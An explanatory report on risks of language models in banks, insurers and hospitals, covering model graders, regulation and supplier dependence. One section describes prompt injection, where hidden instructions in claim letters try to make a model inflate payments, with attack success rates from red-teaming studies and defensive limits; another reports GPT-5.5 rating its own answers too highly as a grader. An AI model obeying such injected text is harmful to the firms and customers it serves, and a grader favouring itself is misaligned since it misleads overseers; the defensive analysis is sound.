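Many of the benchmarks in earlier sections use a second model to mark the answers, which is cheap and quick. Feng and colleagues tested this method by having GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the same pairs of medical answers that specialist doctors had compared, with the systems' names hidden from doctors and models alike.

The model graders generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but disagreed about the rest. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The doctors ranked four systems on five qualities. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to put in order across the five qualities. The last column converts the average tau into a count of those pairs.

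| Grader | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the doctors' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models as a panel | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Tossing a coin would get about 15. GPT-5.5 did worst partly because it rated its own answers much higher than the doctors did, especially for accuracy and usefulness. A panel of all three models, like the one Vishwanath's team used, did not solve the problem here. The model graders also scored the systems further apart than the doctors did. But the doctors often disagreed among themselves, so no grader could have matched them perfectly.

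Ranking medical answers is harder than checking whether a letter has the right excess, and a model may do well at the simpler job. The insurer has to measure that too. Suppose staff mark 1,000 letters by hand and find that the grading model flags 80% of the bad letters (*s*) and 2% of the good ones (*f*). If it later flags a share *F* of all letters, the true error rate is about

*e* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

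If the grader flags 5%, the estimate is 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8%. But this grader cannot help support a limit of 1 in 1,000, because at that error rate it would raise about 25 false alarms for every real error it caught. It could still save time by picking out the 2% of letters for staff to read first, provided they also read a random sample of the others.

### Documents that contain instructions for the model

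A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's letter as one stream of text. Someone who wants a bigger payment can therefore hide instructions in a letter, invoice or email, hoping the model will follow them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A human reader might never see these instructions, since a document can contain text that doesn't show on the page.

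*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. A fraudster can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on agents doing simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents, and about 8% of the time when an attack detector was added. Newer models resist such attacks better, but no supplier can promise that none will succeed.

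The insurer should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes work, and limit the damage it can do. The model that reads incoming letters can return only a few fixed fields, such as the date, the type of damage and the amount claimed, and can't send or pay anything. An ordinary program checks the fields against the policy. A hidden instruction in a letter can then do no worse than make the model report a false amount. If an agent must act, it should have access to only one claimant's file, so that it can't reveal anyone else's.

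Payment limits work the same way. Suppose an agent may settle claims of up to $500 without approval, and up to $10,000 a day in total. If a gang sends 1,000 doctored letters in one day and 3% succeed, 30 payments of $500 would cost $15,000, but the daily limit stops them at $10,000. If the agent could choose any amount, nobody could say in advance how much the firm might lose.

Firms should include harmless examples of such documents in their tests. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because it holds only for letters that arrive at random, and an attacker looks for one that works.

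### Harms that general safety filters miss

Many firms check the main model's input and output with a filter, usually a small model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Developers train most of these filters on subjects such as violence, hate speech and self-harm, but in finance dangerous text can look polite. An adviser might ask for help describing a fund so that a client won't notice the fees, or a chatbot might give a customer personal investment advice without a licence.

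In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg listed harms specific to finance, including financial misconduct, the disclosure of confidential information and biased financial advice. They then ran openly available filters on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke such output, and the filters failed to detect most of it.

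A second Bloomberg study from that year, *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer* by An and colleagues, found that retrieval can weaken a model's own safeguards. The team asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of them without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Even harmless documents could cause unsafe answers. This matters because suppliers often test safety without retrieval.

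These results are from 2025, and both filters and models have changed since. A bank can write its own list of forbidden outputs, collect a few hundred examples of each and measure how many its filter catches. Filters can also block too much for a hospital, where staff need to discuss subjects such as overdoses and sexual health.

### What American bank supervisors expect

For 15 years the main American guidance on this subject was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

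The successor does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and promise a request for information about banks' use of them. An American bank's event model that scores loan applicants would normally fall under the new guidance because it turns data into a number, but the language model that drafts the credit memo for the same loan does not. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, so neither the old text nor the new one covers an agent such as the one FIS sells.

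The new guidance is also milder. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it won't by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now work out many of the concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves.

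On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Despite its name, the framework covers the chatbots, drafting tools and agents that banks already have. In a footnote, the OCC explains that it uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, citing a recent executive order.

Its main principle is that controls should get stronger as the possible consequences of a failure get worse, however simple or advanced the technology. The OCC gives the example of a basic rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that standard, the burst-pipe tool would become much riskier if the insurer let it pay claims.

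The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, testing, monitoring and vendor risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human can be "in the loop", approving each output before it is used, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in. Which one a bank needs may depend on the volume of work, the stakes and whether the bank can undo a mistake. The law firm also lists the range of an agent's permissions among the things an attacker can exploit, which is the reason for the payment limits above.

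The framework creates no enforceable requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. Examiners can still ask about every component, and a bank without answers will struggle to satisfy them. They had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, though most of the largest are national banks under the OCC. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September.

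### The EU's rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for financial firms do not apply yet. It puts the heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. In finance, these are mainly systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, or that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date.

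| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said it gave firms more time to comply with the AI Act because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* warns that the delay doesn't much reduce the work firms have to do.

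The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already in use before the new dates until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for a while. Replacing the foundation model inside it might well count as a significant change. If so, a firm that keeps up with new models would lose the exemption quickly.

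Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, software used only for claims management is not high-risk, and neither are systems whose main purpose is to detect credit fraud, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. The burst-pipe tool is not high-risk, both because it handles claims and because the policy covers a house. The haulage company's credit memo is not high-risk either, because the Act protects natural persons and the borrower is a company. But if a bank builds one assistant for many purposes, and one of them is scoring people who apply for mortgages, the whole assistant becomes high-risk.

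A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the system presents a serious risk, the firm must suspend it. According to *Deployer obligations* from RTR, the Austrian telecoms and broadcasting regulator, firms must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them under their own sector's record-keeping rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers about such a system before using it on the job. Under the Commission's *Article 27*, a bank or insurer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it uses AI for credit scoring or for life or health insurance.

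Firms that build their own applications take on more duties under the EU AI Act. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system counts as the provider of that system, even though it didn't make the model. It must manage risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements before using it. To do this, the bank will need information that only the model's maker has, so it should negotiate a contract term early that requires the maker to supply it.

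### Insurance commissioners and the FDA

American states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which about half the states have since issued in some form. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for governing and testing its AI, including systems it buys. Its contracts should allow audits and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators. The NAIC also reminds insurers that laws against unfair treatment apply to decisions made by software.

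The bulletin gives examiners little help in finding out what an insurer actually does, so the NAIC has developed an evaluation tool. Its questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, which systems carry the most risk and what data they use. A dozen states signed up to pilot the tool in 2026. An insurer that has kept its test sets, results and approvals should already have most of the answers.

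The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some hospital software as medical devices. It generally does not regulate billing software or AI scribes that only draft notes. A 2016 law also excludes software that advises doctors if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

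The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes medical sense. It has treated urgent alarms more strictly, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the software's reasoning.

Under the fourth condition, a tool is exempt from regulation partly because a professional can check its advice. But the family doctors in Biro's study could check their drafts too, and they missed most of the errors. For a scribe or a medical search tool, the hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

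## What happens if the supplier changes, withdraws or fails?

A firm's approval covers only the model it tested, and a firm that rents a model doesn't decide how long it stays available or who may use it. The supplier can retire a version, suffer an outage or cut off a region. A flaw in the supplier's model can also affect hundreds of firms at once.

### When a version retires

Retirement is the mildest of these events because it comes with a date. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice. A firm can rerun its locked test set on the replacement in an afternoon, but it has to move every application built on the old version by the same date. If a bank has 20 applications on one model, and one validator needs two weeks for each to rerun the tests, fix the prompt and sign off, the work would take 40 weeks, compared with the 26 weeks in the notice period.

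An unnoticed change to a model can do more damage than an announced one. Suppliers often offer both a dated version, which stays fixed until the supplier retires it, and a general name that always points to the newest version. An insurer whose software uses the general name can get a different model overnight. Buyers of finished products are more exposed. For example, the vendor of an ambient scribe can change the model inside it without the hospital noticing. A hospital can ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes.

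### When the service goes down

An outage can come without warning, and how much it disrupts a firm depends on how far the firm has reorganised its work around the model. Suppose the home insurer answers 2,000 letters a day. If the model drafts the replies, a handler spends three minutes checking each one, so the day's letters take 100 hours of work, or about 14 people. Without a draft, each reply takes 12 minutes. If the insurer has cut its team to 14, they will answer about 500 letters on a day without the model and need overtime to clear the other 1,500. An insurer that kept a bigger team would face little disruption.

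Banks and hospitals publish almost nothing about supplier failures, so the best-documented case involves the cloud services that models run on. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a major cloud outage in October 2025 hit numerous financial firms. The fault was at Amazon Web Services, and some customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts. The outage had nothing to do with AI, but many firms rent their models through the same few clouds.

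### Why Hong Kong's bankers lost Claude

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan each decided in 2026 to stop their Hong Kong staff from using Claude. Goldman's staff had used it through an internal AI platform. In April, after consulting Anthropic and reading its contract strictly, Goldman concluded that nobody in Hong Kong should use any Anthropic product, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*.

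In June JPMorgan removed Claude from the list of approved models available to its Hong Kong staff. techpartner.news' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026) attributes this to the wording of the usage terms in the bank's licence. JPMorgan declined to comment, but a source quoted in FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026) pointed to Anthropic's ban on using its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Anthropic fears that Chinese companies could train their own models on Claude's answers.

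Semafor describes JPMorgan as also under pressure from the US government, which had just restricted Anthropic's two newest models. The contract seems a better explanation for the removal, because JPMorgan also removed older Claude models that the government's order did not cover.

Staff could still use other models. Goldman's staff in Hong Kong kept ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Digital Today, and JPMorgan's could choose from the other models on its list. Programmers probably lost the most, since these tools have spread fastest in coding. Neither bank has published an estimate of the cost.

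In early August, the crypto exchange OKX stopped giving Claude to staff who were in Hong Kong or travelling through China, after its whole company account was suspended. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude* (2026) reports that OKX has since got the account back and will send those employees' requests to other suitable models. An entire company can therefore lose access because of where a few employees are, which gives a bank good reason to read the terms as strictly as Goldman did.

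### Three days after launch

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic could not block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

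Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic was not a neutral party, but no supplier can rule out such bypasses, so access to another model could be suspended for the same reason.

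Few banks are likely to have suffered much, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to move regulated work onto it, and every older Claude model kept running. The same order against a model that firms had used for a year would have stopped approved applications on a Friday evening, and contractual notice clauses would not have helped. A self-hosted copy would have kept working, though an order aimed at users could stop that too.

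### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second supplier protects against all this. Whether it also protects against errors depends on how often two models go wrong together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, looking only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

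| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (14,042 questions) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (12,032 questions) | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder for a bank to use its two best options to check each other.

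Suppose a bank has two models read 10,000 credit files, and a person checks only the files where their answers differ. The first model misreads 500. If the second were equally good and its errors unrelated, it would misread 25 of those 500 and give the same wrong answer on about 8. If it instead misread half of the 500 and gave the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those, the person would miss 150 errors. The half is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues' 60% applies only when both models are wrong. A bank can measure both rates on its own files.

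These results came from 2025 models answering exam-style questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts, though a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on what counts as independence, and that some questions are hard for everyone. That is a fair reason not to blame the models, but a bank that uses a second model to check the first still has a problem, because a table that misleads both will get through whatever the cause. Pairing models can still help, as it seemed to in the test on scanned Treasury accounts.

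Now suppose the haulage company applies to three banks, and all three use the same model. In each credit memo, the model misses the words "in thousands" and gives the debt as 3.0 times earnings, so the company gets three loans that no bank should have made. A shared model can also lead several banks to refuse the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The figure does not carry over directly to lenders, because they can approve everyone who qualifies.

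*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) points to a similar problem in lending. It tested four small open-weight models on real American mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents, and on copies with the home's location changed to a White area. Three of the models matched the lender's actual reasons for refusal less well on the minority-area version, which suggests that they were adding reasons of their own. The average shift was small, at most 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two of the three models belong to the Llama family.

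Human prejudice varies more from firm to firm than the bias of a shared model does. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites an experiment in which the callback rate for Black applicants was on average 2.1 percentage points lower than for White applicants, with large differences between employers. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer could try another, but this is less likely to help if every firm's model has the same bias. Some economists argue that shared models nevertheless help most applicants, because a person whom one firm rates highly gets several offers and can take the best. By the same logic, a creditworthy borrower would get a cheaper loan, but one whom the model wrongly rates as risky would get none.

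### Keeping a replacement ready

| Preparation | Retired version | Outage | Access cut | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier behind one interface | Works | Works, unless both use the same cloud | Worked in Hong Kong | Helps somewhat |
| Open-weight model in reserve | Works | Works if machines are ready | Works best | Helps somewhat |
| Exit terms | Buy time | Little use | Little use against a government order | No use |
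| Tests that staff can rerun | Shorten the switch | Must be done beforehand | Must be done beforehand | Measure them |

A firm can put several suppliers behind one interface by having its applications send every request to a single program, which passes it to whichever model the firm has chosen. The firm can switch models by changing one setting, though it still needs a prompt that works on the new model and confidentiality terms with that model's maker. JPMorgan's drop-down list is a version of this arrangement for staff.

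Staff time is the main cost of keeping a second model ready. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year takes two weeks to prepare each application, the cost is about $8,000 per application, or $160,000 for all 20 of the bank's. Sending 5% of everyday work to the second model, so that someone notices when it stops working well, would add only $1,500 to a yearly bill of $30,000. A firm might reasonably prepare only the applications it could not do without for a week.

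A second supplier can greatly reduce downtime. If each supplier is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If both run on one cloud that is itself down 0.1% of the time, the firm loses both for almost nine hours a year.

An open-weight model in reserve costs almost nothing to store, but the machines to run it are expensive, and a firm that plans to rent them only in an emergency may find other firms renting them too. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best rented ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight group on one index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The lag matters less for approved applications, which often run on older models anyway. A firm that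 has stayed on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 until that version's retirement this month might lose no quality by switching to an open-weight model. The lag matters more for long agent tasks, and a bank whose policy rules out Chinese models has weaker ones to choose from.

Exit terms should cover how much notice the supplier gives, how long it keeps an old version running, and how the firm gets its stored data back. The firm should also keep its own copy of every prompt and fine-tuning example, so that it can tune a replacement.

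### Is a large supplier safer than the firm's own machine?

For a single firm, relying on a supplier is often safer than running its own model. techUK, a trade body whose members include the big cloud companies, argues that British finance firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", as Wraight reports, provided they have control and choice. techUK has an interest in that conclusion, but the engineering supports it. A large supplier has many data centres and people on call all night. The insurer in the cost example would have one machine and one engineer, who would sometimes be away.

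The argument for using a more reliable supplier weakens when every firm uses the same one. Suppose 100 banks each run their own model, and each system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. On average, one bank's system is down at any moment while the other 99 keep working. If all 100 move to a supplier that is down for only 44 hours a year, each bank halves its downtime, but all 100 are down at the same time. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that with shared providers "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". In the 2026 UK survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

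### What regulators can require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and have a tested exit plan for any service that supports a critical function. A rented model would normally count as such a service. European regulators also oversee the suppliers they consider critical. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). None of the 19 is a stand-alone AI developer. Daily penalties for a supplier that refuses to cooperate can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

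Britain has had the power to oversee critical third parties since 2023 but took three years to use it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury had not designated any major AI or cloud provider as critical. The MPs wanted this done by the end of the year, along with stress tests for shocks caused by AI. In April the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

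The Treasury then designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google makes Gemini, but the regime covers only specified systemic services, so designating Google Cloud does not by itself bring the model under supervision.

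Regulators have some reason not to designate model makers for now, since models can be easier to replace than cloud services. Goldman's Hong Kong staff could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini at once, while moving a bank's records to another cloud can take years. That reason will weaken as firms build agents that depend on how one model behaves, which makes switching harder. Regulators can require a designated supplier to plan for outages, but they could not have stopped the US government from ordering Fable 5 off the market, and financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

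Hospitals fall outside both regimes, but HIPAA's security rules require American hospitals to have a contingency plan for systems that hold patient records. The plan for an ambient scribe can be simple, because doctors can type the notes themselves if the clinic leaves them enough time between patients.
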